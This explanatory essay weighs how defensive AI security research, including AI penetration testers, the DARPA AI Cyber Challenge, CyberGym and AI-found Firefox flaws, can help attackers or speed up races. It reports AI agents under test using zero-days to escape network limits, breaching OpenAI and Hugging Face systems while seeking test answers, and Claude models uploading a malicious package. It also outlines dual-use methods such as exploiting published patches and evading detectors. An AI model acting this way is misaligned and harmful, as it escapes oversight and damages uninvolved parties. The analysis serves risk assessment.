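# When Defensive AI Research Helps Attackers or Speeds Up Races

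## How research meant to protect society could harm it

Defensive research is machine learning research meant to protect people and institutions from attack, error or manipulation. Examples include systems that find software flaws so that developers can fix them, forecast political events so that governments can make better decisions, and recognize manipulative text so that readers can resist it. The people behind these threats can also read the papers and download the code, and the help they get this way is called offensive spillover. A rival company or state that sees the work may also hurry or take less care, which is called race acceleration. Defensive research may cause more harm than it prevents. Its net effect is the difference between the two, each compared with what would have happened without the research.

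The clearest example is a program that breaks into computer systems on request. Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their systems with permission and report how they got in, so that the company can fix the weakness. CyberStrikeAI gave this job to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and anyone could download its code for free from GitHub. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the project in late September 2026 and shut down the free version about two months later because intruders were using it to automate attacks, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). The project's page had warned users to run it only on systems they owned or had permission to test. The Russian security company Kaspersky nevertheless found it in a campaign against educational organizations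 in Africa and Latin America, where it took the intruders from exploring the network to controlling all of it. By the time ThreatBook removed the code, other developers had made more than 1,300 copies, and some are still online.

The program takes the same steps for a hired tester as for a thief. The only difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, which the program cannot check.

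### Flaws, fixes and the time between them

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. For example, a photo viewer might write data into parts of memory it should leave alone when a photo file gives a false width. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw, in this case a doctored photo that installs spyware when the victim opens it.

A flaw is a zero-day as long as the company that makes the product does not know about it. A spy agency that finds the flaw in March and keeps quiet can use it against every customer. When the company finds out, it publishes a fix and enters the flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, where each entry is called a CVE. The flaw is now an N-day. Anyone can read about it, and attackers can still use it against any phone whose owner has not updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public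 and users installing it. If the fix comes out on the first of the month and a hospital installs it on the thirtieth, the hospital's patch gap is 29 days.

### The 2021 and 2022 research agendas

The idea that machine learning researchers should take up this work as a matter of AI safety owes much to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a roadmap by four researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. Most of it covers how to make models withstand unusual or hostile inputs, spot hazards in them, and give them the right goals. The last part, which they called systemic safety, covers the setting in which people use the models and has two topics, cybersecurity and institutional decision-making.

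They gave several reasons for the work on cybersecurity. AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who breaks the software may gain control of the AI. Some AI systems may be too dangerous to spread, so the computers that hold them have to be secure. AI might also make hacking easier. Hacking took specialized skill in 2021, but the authors worried that someone could adapt a strong model to let unskilled people attack targets such as power grids.

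Offense and defense in computer security have traditionally helped each other, since people who learn to break in also learn what to fix. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that this link would weaken as attackers gained a larger choice of cheap options, so they also advised researchers to concentrate on "techniques that are clearly defensive". Their own list of projects doesn't entirely follow this advice. Detecting intruders and recognizing disguised malicious code fit it well, but analyzing code to find vulnerabilities fits badly because attackers could also use a list of unfixed flaws.

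A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) set a stricter standard, favoring work that others could not easily turn into attack techniques, such as threat detectors rather than automated penetration testers. CyberStrikeAI never met that standard. The paper also described a longer chain of harm, in which a large automated attack on infrastructure could set great powers against each other and give their governments strong reasons to develop terrible weapons.

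The argument for the decision-making topic draws on the Cold War, when nuclear weapons worked reliably but misunderstandings between governments still produced several close calls. By this reasoning, even reliable AI is unsafe in the hands of institutions that make bad decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed AI forecasters for political leaders and military command centers, and advisory systems to raise considerations the leaders had missed. They called the approach speculative and warned that leaders might rely too heavily on the forecasts, and that careless presentation might encourage them to take risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika kept the topic on their list but marked it tentative, in case nobody could build such tools without also making AI more capable in general.

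### Objections to the "clearly defensive" rule

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, reject the focus on purely defensive work. Tailoring a break-in to one victim used to take scarce expert labor, so attackers reserved it for rich targets and hit everyone else with crude automated attacks. AI agents make tailored attacks cheap, so an attacker who tries thousands of targets can profit from a handful of successes. The restrictions that AI companies put on their models do little to prevent this, because attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which their makers cannot withdraw or monitor. Defenders therefore need to know how such attacks will work before they happen, and Zhuo and colleagues think they can only learn this at the necessary scale by building attacking agents of their own. The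 researchers would keep those agents inside cyber ranges, which are isolated replicas of real networks that log every action, and release only the results, such as patches and agents that can detect and repair but not attack.

Much depends on the isolation. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, running with reduced safeguards, used zero-days to get past network restrictions. While looking for the answers to a test, the agents compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows that a leading laboratory has already got the engineering of isolation wrong, though it doesn't prove that no range can hold such an agent. The dispute is also narrower than the titles suggest. Zhuo and colleagues would not have put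 CyberStrikeAI on GitHub either; they disagree with the 2022 rule about whether to build such a tool at all.

A detector built for defense can help attackers learn to evade it. A detector is a model that scores how likely an item is to be harmful, as a spam filter does with each email. An attacker with a copy can turn it into a reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to increase, by giving a text generator a point whenever the detector passes its text as harmless. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the word transferability for how readily defensive knowledge can be turned to attack in this way. They cite the team behind Grover, a fake news generator built to study defenses. Articles that had slipped past Grover's detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the team trained the detector on many of them.

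"Clearly defensive" describes a tool's purpose and usual use better than it describes the tool itself. The rule still has some force, since a stolen detector helps an attacker evade that detector, while a stolen penetration-testing tool can break into systems.

### Four routes to harm

Defensive research can cause harm in four ways. Attackers can use the tools it produces. They can also use its by-products, such as datasets, tests or published fixes. The research can speed up the development of a general capability. Finally, it can change what rivals expect of each other, and therefore how fast they move.

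CyberStrikeAI is one of several tools that attackers have used off the shelf. Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reports that Chinese-speaking attackers using Cairn, another freely available AI penetration tester, got access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers intrusions with ARTEX and similar programs. Both reports cover only the harm. Nobody has counted the vulnerabilities that honest testers fixed with the same programs, or knows how many of the victims would have lost data to an older tool.

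The by-products of defensive research are easier to overlook. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes a way to train a detector of vulnerable code by setting it against an attacker model, which is given a location in a program and a type of weakness and learns to hide a working flaw there. According to the ethics statement, the attacker exists only to train the detector, and the work introduces no new type of weakness. But the experiment still produces a model with practice in hiding flaws, and what happens to that model matters as much as what happens to the detector. Tests can also have harmful uses. Zhuo and colleagues note that an exploit either works or fails, which makes cyber ranges well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a reward signal. A range built to measure hacking skill can therefore also be used to teach it. Published fixes show attackers which lines of code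 were wrong, and attackers can use that knowledge during the patch gap.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give the fullest account of the worry that safety research can also advance general capabilities, an effect they call capabilities externalities. A researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure by improving only the specific ability it tests or by making the whole model smarter, and a smarter model can do more good or more damage. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything seen in training. Models that did better on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, tended to do better at anomaly detection, though some methods improved detection without raising ImageNet accuracy by much. They ask researchers to measure both safety and general capabilities and to show that the balance between them improved.

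Some researchers reply that they need stronger models to study safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of people already work on stronger models, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. But if so many people are doing that work, a safety project that accidentally makes models stronger probably adds little to overall progress.

Research can cause harm without being misused if it changes what rivals expect. A government that reads a credible forecast of very powerful AI within three years may start a crash program, even if the forecasters published it to encourage caution. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the danger of haste with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing took unsafe shortcuts to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that visible safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies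 to release models earlier. They saw this as a future concern because many companies had no safety research team in 2022. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse, not effects like military instability, so a project could pass every test they propose and still speed up a race.

### Four questions to ask of every case

Who can use a research result depends on what the researchers release. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a new scientific idea mostly helps groups that are already strong. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could write it themselves from the paper, and a finished model helps people who cannot pay to train their own. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Tools like CyberStrikeAI seem to have extended that zone to less skilled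 people. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, the Italian government's cyber incident team said that even attackers with little organization can now reach a level that used to depend on skilled operators.

Restricting access, the obvious response, also shuts out some defenders. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic let some big American companies use Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding flaws and writing exploits than publicly sold models. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), firms with access disclosed more vulnerabilities, with no detectable loss of quality and no slowdown in fixing them. Independent researchers who hunt for flaws for bounties did not get access.

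The next factor is the counterfactual, meaning what attackers and defenders would have had if the researchers had not done the work or not published it. If a criminal gang would have found the photo viewer's flaw on its own within a week, publishing it saved the gang at most a week. The same applies to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defender is sometimes a company like Facebook, whose many AI researchers might well have reached the insight first.

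Researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than assume that publication is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. If ten groups each excuse their paper by pointing to the other nine, all ten papers appear and no group counts the harm. The net effect is hard to measure one paper at a time, because almost any single paper will look harmless. In many cases it makes more sense to assess a whole line of research.

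How fast each side turns a research result into action depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend in a given field at a given time. For nuclear weapons, the balance strongly favors attack because no city has an adequate defense against them. For software, it varies with the program and the AI in use. Heldt and colleagues tested AI systems on both attacking and repairing the same flaws. In five software environments whose flaws had no public solution, the systems scored higher at repair in two and higher at attack in three. On 209 publicly known memory flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. The balance was more favorable to defenders with GPT-5.3-Codex almost entirely because it was worse at attack. Even after the defending system had stopped the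 original exploit, a different exploit got through in 92 of 524 checks.

Those scores measure what AI does in a test, but defenders still have to get fixes onto real machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI tools have no standard method of quality assurance, which makes them hard to adopt in sectors where reliability is essential, while attackers don't need that assurance. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) suggests that many areas may lack engineering, maintenance and adoption more than ideas. If so, another good defensive paper may help attackers sooner than it helps anyone else. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expected attackers to gain more in the short term, partly for such reasons. They found that defenders used AI mostly for testing software and detecting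 attacks, with no evidence of large-scale adoption even in testing, and that repairing flaws was still slow and labor-intensive. They thought a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage.

The last factor is how easily the harm can be repaired. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems by hand everywhere. Social habits may be harder still to change. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing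 software flaws does. They had in mind AI that imitates people. AI that finds software flaws falls somewhere in between, because makers can patch the flaws but nobody can recall copies of the tool.

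## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and the public release of bug-finding systems

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams had to build systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The organizers chose open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, because much critical infrastructure depends on them. After the final in August 2025, the teams published their systems. The contest is therefore a useful case for studying what attackers and defenders each gain when a government pays for bug-finding tools that anyone can then use.

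### The rules and the planted flaws

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the contest from the teams' code and the organizers' records. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where each received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Their systems then ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams could not intervene.

In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, systems wrote exploits to attack each other's custom-built programs. The AI Cyber Challenge used real programs written in C and Java and did not require exploits. A system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing, and then write a fix.

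The organizers set 48 scored tasks containing 63 flaws. In 16 tasks the system examined a whole codebase, and in 32 it examined a single change to the code, as it would when a developer submits new work. Eight tasks had no planted flaw, so any flaw a system found there was real. The organizers wrote most of the 63 flaws by hand and modeled them on old ones, because a language model might have been trained on published flaws. The flaws may not have been very hard. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, thought the ones in his own code were rather straightforward, according to daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025).

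A fix earned three to six points depending on speed, while an input that demonstrated the flaw earned one or two. The organizers weighted the scores by how much each kind of result helps developers, who by then had plenty of bug reports. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recounts that curl stopped paying for bug reports after unconfirmed AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The judges tested each fix against every team's crashing inputs, so a fix that blocked only one way of triggering the flaw could fail. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score for errors, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

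### What the systems found and what it cost

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* credited the teams with finding 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and fixing 43 (61%). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) give the same percentages in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*. These figures are out of date because the contest's administrator later recounted and found only 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now puts the shares at 86% and 68%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, though the page mistakenly describes it as a share of the flaws identified. The teams fixed 80% of the flaws they found.

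Both versions pool seven systems, and a flaw counts if any one of them found it. Buttercup, the second-placed system, found 28 flaws and fixed 19, according to *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, a presentation by its builder, the security firm Trail of Bits. That is about half the pooled number of flaws found and somewhat less than half the number fixed.

The systems analyzed 54 million lines of code and found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The teams wrote 11 fixes for them, all in Java programs, and none for the six real flaws in C. On the planted flaws, they did about equally well in both languages. Six flaws is a small sample, but the result suggests that the planted flaws made fixing look easier than it is.

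DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task. A task is any successful submission, which could be a crashing input, a fix, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a bundle linking these, so a single flaw can involve several tasks. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That comes to roughly $8,300 for every planted flaw fixed, though the teams duplicated much of each other's work. Buttercup's bill was about $40,000, or about $2,100 per fix, which a criminal gang could probably afford as easily as a software company.

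### Inside a bug-finding system

If a photo viewer has a hidden flaw in how it reads image files, for example, the system first searches for the flaw, usually by fuzzing, which means feeding the viewer huge numbers of slightly damaged photos and watching for crashes. A small piece of code called a harness passes each photo to the part of the viewer under test. Randomly damaged photos rarely get past the viewer's early checks, so the finalists had language models read the code and write scripts that generate photos well-formed enough to pass those checks but odd enough to reach code that earlier photos had missed. Five of the seven teams also had a model pick out suspicious passages of code and try to write a photo that would trigger a flaw there. The two methods help each other, since even a model's failed photo can give the fuzzer a useful starting point.

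Next the system confirms the flaw by checking that the photo reliably crashes the viewer. A language model then writes a fix and the system rebuilds the viewer. Finally the system runs the crashing photo again, along with the project's own tests, to see whether the flaw is gone and ordinary photos still open.

An attacker can use the search and the confirmation unchanged. They produce a photo that crashes the viewer, which is a good start on an exploit, but the attacker still has to make it install spyware. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of what AI can do with software flaws, judge that three of the four stages help both sides and that only writing the fix is mainly defensive. Testing a fix helps attackers too, presumably because a tool that can detect an incomplete fix also shows which "fixed" programs are still vulnerable.

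Writing the fix may also be the stage AI does worst. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two leading models six serious flaws to fix and seldom got a complete repair. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six hard cases are too few to show how well AI writes fixes in general. By contrast, Lbath and colleagues cite a pipeline OpenAI runs for partners, in which only 0.53% of fixes had to be undone.

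The same design has since been scaled up well beyond the contest. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run that validated 948 flaws in Linux and wrote patches for them, for $1.2 million. Each flaw would let an ordinary user gain greater control of the machine. OpenAI's pipeline also writes exploits, the step that DARPA left out.

### The release and who used it

Four teams published their systems on the day of the results, and DARPA later announced that all seven had published theirs. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* also includes the contest's infrastructure, its tasks and a benchmark for comparing models.

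DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued that existing methods of finding and fixing flaws are slow and expensive and depend on too few people, while adversaries were already using AI. CyberScoop reported that Andrew Carney, the program's manager, hoped developers would run the systems while writing software, before any flaw reached users. He also wanted other people to improve on them. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that used their systems on software that matters to critical infrastructure.

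By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000 of the prize money, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Infrastructure companies were slower to sign up. Theori, the third-place team, had agreements with fewer than five of them, which one of its researchers blamed on red tape and on companies believing their own staff were sufficient. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, working with the US health department.

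These are real gains, but the teams got them by running their own systems, which they could have done without publishing the code. Chin and colleagues examined all seven releases more than half a year later and found them largely unusable by anyone but their makers. The winning system, Atlantis, needed over 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organizers had since shut down. Buttercup was an exception, since Trail of Bits (2025) offered a version that runs on a laptop. Chin and colleagues then built a framework that runs the contest systems without the old cloud, moved Atlantis onto it, and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects. Most of the group works at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind Atlantis, so even this success came partly from insiders.

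The obstacles that kept volunteers from using the code also kept criminals from using it, and the new framework, which is public too, helps both groups. The AI tools used in documented break-ins, such as CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and ARTEX, attack running networks, and none is a finalist's system. A gang trying to get into a school's network has little use for a program that needs source code and produces crashes. A spy agency looking for zero-days in common open-source libraries would have more use for one. Its victims could not tell how it found the flaw, so the lack of a known case of attackers using a finalist's system is less reassuring than it seems.

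### What an outsider could have done anyway

The release matters less if ordinary AI models could already do the same job. RunSybil, a startup whose AI agents hack company software to find its weak points (Goldman, 2026), supposedly reproduced the contest's top results in 2026 with general-purpose models for about $600. If so, two years of engineering by seven teams would have added little for attackers or defenders. The claim is unverified, though, and a newer model tested in 2026 might have seen the planted flaws in its training data, because DARPA had committed to publishing the tasks. The organizers had written new flaws for the contest to avoid this problem.

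The firmer evidence is mixed. All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, one of the finalist teams, had the general coding agent Claude Code solve a contest task involving a flaw in the image library libpng, but this was only one task, and a sample one. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, reports the opposite result on a harder test. Semgrep tested five general models on two flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, and none found either without hints that gave most of the answer away. Semgrep's explanation is that checking a known discovery is far easier than making one, which is also a reason to doubt cheap replications in general.

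General-purpose models soon improved. According to Lbath and colleagues, an open-weight system first found real flaws unaided in April 2026, when Google's Chrome team confirmed its reports. By August, people were also worried about cheaper mid-range models, according to Johnson's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026).

The released code was therefore most valuable between August 2025 and the spring of 2026, when outsiders found it hardest to run, so it probably did little for either attackers or defenders. The contest itself did more good by paying skilled teams to build the systems and then run them on software that people use. DARPA could have had most of that benefit with a restricted release, but other researchers would have lost the chance to check and combine the designs, which Chin and colleagues have shown has some value.

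### CyberGym and the training of GLM-5.3

The contest's tasks are public tests, which can also be used to train AI systems. The best-known example in this field is CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built from 1,507 confirmed flaws in 188 software projects. An agent gets a project's code and must produce an input that triggers the known flaw. The test covers the stages that attackers can reuse and does not ask the agent to fix the flaw.

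The best CyberGym score that Zhuo and colleagues listed in February 2026 was 28.9%. By late August, a system from the security vendor TrendAI had reached 97%, according to *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (Gibson, 2026).

The Chinese company Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3, its open-weight model of August 2026. It trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights, the files needed to run the model, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, but admitted that it could not control what people did with the model afterwards. It also presented the release as a gift to defenders, saying its models had found more than 2,400 flaws and would scan open-source projects on request.

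Axios does not report which tasks the model practiced on, so it is unclear whether they included CyberGym's. Those tasks would have suited the purpose because each comes with code and automatic grading, and Zhuo and colleagues cite CyberGym when they explain why such environments are good for reinforcement learning. But Z.ai could have trained the model in much the same way without using CyberGym, because the benchmark's flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. The DARPA contest drew on the same service.

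Bengio and colleagues describe signs that test questions for ordinary programming had leaked into training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, models reproduced up to 35% of the text word for word, compared with 18% on similar tasks from other tests. This is reason to suspect leaks elsewhere, but it is not direct evidence about GLM-5.3.

A model that had memorized the answers to 1,507 old flaws would score well but help attackers very little. The test would give attackers real help if the model had learned from those flaws how to find new ones. GLM-5.3 looks more like a model with real skill, because it also did well on separate tests of building exploits, including one, cited by Lbath and colleagues, on flaws in browser engines. It is still unknown how much of that skill came from public tests.

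CyberGym is also useful to defenders. AI companies, including Anthropic, report scores on it when they release models, which lets outsiders judge how dangerous a new model might be. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes a later project, directed from Berkeley, that measures whether agents can write exploits. That project could give earlier warning than CyberGym, but it could also be better practice for an attacking model because it covers the step from a crash to a break-in.

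### Tests that reached real companies

Testing how well a model can attack requires giving it a target. In 2026, several models attacked companies that were not part of the test. Lbath and colleagues write that the July incident at OpenAI lasted days to weeks, as agents under evaluation turned to outside systems without human direction. Hugging Face and the evaluation group METR independently confirmed this.

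Similar cases followed at Anthropic and Meta. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four break-ins by its Claude models during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

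Hugging Face had to investigate a breach whose risk it had never accepted. According to Axios, safeguards on leading US models kept them from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai. Safeguards meant to stop attackers thus hindered a victim, which is one of the better arguments for releasing open-weight models, even though the breach began with a US company's own safety testing.

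### The case for teaching agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues had published their argument for building attacking agents five months before the July incident. Once agents make tailored attacks cheap, they expect attackers to target small or old systems that skilled criminals used to leave alone, such as a niche web service or an industrial device that hardly anyone maintains. Defenders already look for flaws, but a list of flaws doesn't show which ones an attacker would use or what would happen next. They think defenders therefore need agents that carry out the attack, and they want those agents to learn from practice in cyber ranges instead of following steps written by experts.

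They considered the objection that criminals will find AI too unreliable to use, and replied that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were also unreliable at first but still made money. Intrusions using Cairn and CyberStrikeAI have since proved them right. Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 also supports their premise that attackers will get capable agents whatever defenders decide, but their proposed safeguards have held up less well.

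One safeguard is staged release, in which the developer measures how well each version attacks and assigns it to a tier that determines where and how it may run. The best objection, from the same paper's passage on why access controls fail, is that restricted models can leak and other people can copy or rebuild them. Staging would then delay attackers' access, perhaps by about eight months, which is how far Lbath and colleagues estimate open-weight models trail closed ones on security tests.

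Zhuo and colleagues also propose an isolated cyber range with logs that nobody can alter undetected. Events in 2026 cast doubt on whether this works in practice. At OpenAI, the agents broke through the network restrictions, and at Anthropic, someone had left the connection open. Zhuo and colleagues could fairly answer that neither test met their standard, but their proposal would have many more organizations try to meet a standard that two of the world's best-funded laboratories missed.

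The last safeguard is to release only defensive agents, trained on what the attacking ones learn. But an agent that can detect a flaw and explain its cause has already done the searching for an attacker. If only patching is mainly defensive, as Lbath and colleagues judge, a safe agent would only repair flaws that other people have found. Such an agent would be useful, but it would do much less than Zhuo and colleagues promise.

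It is also unclear whether defenders lack what attacking agents would give them. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. In the coordinated disclosures they tracked, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Attacking agents could help maintainers choose which flaws to fix first, which is probably the best argument for building them, but they would also add to the flaws that need fixing.

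## Firefox in 2026: finding flaws, fixing them, and exploiting the fixes

Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users, provides one of the best-documented cases of AI-assisted defense. Its maker, Mozilla, develops it in public, so anyone can read the code and see each change. Early in 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla began using AI models to find flaws in the browser. Two research teams, one at Anthropic, then tested whether AI could turn Firefox's published fixes into attacks.

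### From 22 flaws to 423 fixes

Anthropic picked Firefox because it is complex and among the most thoroughly tested open-source programs. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced many old Firefox flaws, but it might have seen them in training, so the researchers asked it for flaws that nobody had reported. They started with the JavaScript engine, which runs the small programs inside web pages. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found the first one in 20 minutes. While the researchers were checking and reporting it, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Within two weeks it had found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025.

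Mozilla then built its own system for finding flaws. It had tried older models such as GPT-4 on its code, but they raised too many false alarms. The new system has the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, which exposes most of the false alarms. When Mozilla got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, it put the stronger model into the same system. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Two of the flaws fixed that spring were 15 and 20 years old.

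Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 60 to 70 a month in February and March and 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The AI system found 271 of the 423 and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about two thirds of them also with AI, so AI found roughly four in five of the bugs fixed that month.

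Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. A high rating doesn't mean an attacker could use the flaw to take over a computer, because Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash and doesn't write exploits to check. Firefox also runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process with little access to the rest of the machine, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to get into the sandbox and another to get out.

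Fixing the flaws took far more labor than finding them, with over 100 people contributing code. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) use the Firefox figures to argue that the scarce resource is now the time to check reports and to repair and ship code, rather than the ability to find flaws. They calculate the cost of each accepted fix by adding the costs of generating reports, checking them, preparing repairs, and having maintainers review and release them, then dividing the total by the number of genuine reports. If a project gets 100 reports, 75 of them genuine, and spends $1,000 generating them and $30,000 on human work, each fix costs about $413. If the AI model were free, each fix would still cost $400.

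### How a fix gives away the flaw

Attackers locate a flaw by comparing the code before and after the fix. For example, if a photo viewer's developers add a check on a photo's stated width, an attacker can infer that the older version accepts a false width.

This comparison used to take scarce specialists days or weeks, which gave users time to update. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix that would have stopped it. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 publicly known flaws.

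To give attackers as little information as possible, Mozilla labels security fixes as ordinary improvements and usually keeps the detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships. In May 2026 it made an exception and published 12 reports on recently fixed flaws, to persuade other projects to start searching their own code the same way. This put Firefox users who were slow to update at greater risk, mostly for the benefit of people using other software.

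The disguise doesn't hide the code. The patch gap for Firefox has two parts. The first runs from when Mozilla puts a fix into its public code until it ships the release containing that fix, and the second lasts until users restart the browser. During the first part, even careful users cannot get the fix.

### Anthropic's test on 18 fixes

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how fast AI could do the specialists' work. It used 18 fixes that Mozilla had shipped for the JavaScript engine in Firefox 148 and 149. For each fix, a model got the changed lines of code, the name of the affected component, the severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The model did not get Mozilla's own test for the flaw, the security advisory, the original bug report, or internet access.

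The model first had to find an input that crashed the old copy of the engine but not the new one, which ruled out unrelated bugs. The model then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file that web code should not be able to reach, again only on the old copy. Each model had three attempts at each step.

Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public, triggered 11 flaws and exploited two with its safeguards off. The median fix was public for 19 days before the release that contained it. Users waited 18 days for the fix to the first flaw that Mythos Preview exploited.

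Three months earlier, Ben Asher and colleagues had spent about $4,000 running Opus 4.6 several hundred times on flaws it had found, and got two crude exploits. They concluded that defenders had the advantage, because finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it, but warned that this was unlikely to last. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about a month later.

The test's main limit is that it used the engine alone. In the full browser, the sandbox would have contained these exploits, so an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw. The researchers also chose the 18 fixes, which a real attacker would have to recognize among many routine changes. The timings are from the fastest of three attempts, but this matters less because an attacker can run several attempts at once. Training data probably didn't help much, because the fixes date from early 2026, about the same time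 as a set of Windows flaws that the researchers chose for being newer than the models' training data.

Mythos Preview triggered 18 of those 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. It also built eight exploits, at about $2,000 each, that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those.

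### Epoch AI's attacks on six releases

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the full browser with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model. The group gave the model a Firefox release, a few simple tools, and all the information public on the day of the release, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German report on the study, the model then worked alone and had to recognize the disguised security fixes and choose which ones to use.

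GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that reads a file from a visitor's computer and sends it to the attacker as soon as the visitor opens the page. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a person logged in to a website. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours per attempt and succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between September 17 and October 26, 2026. The fastest success took 12 hours.

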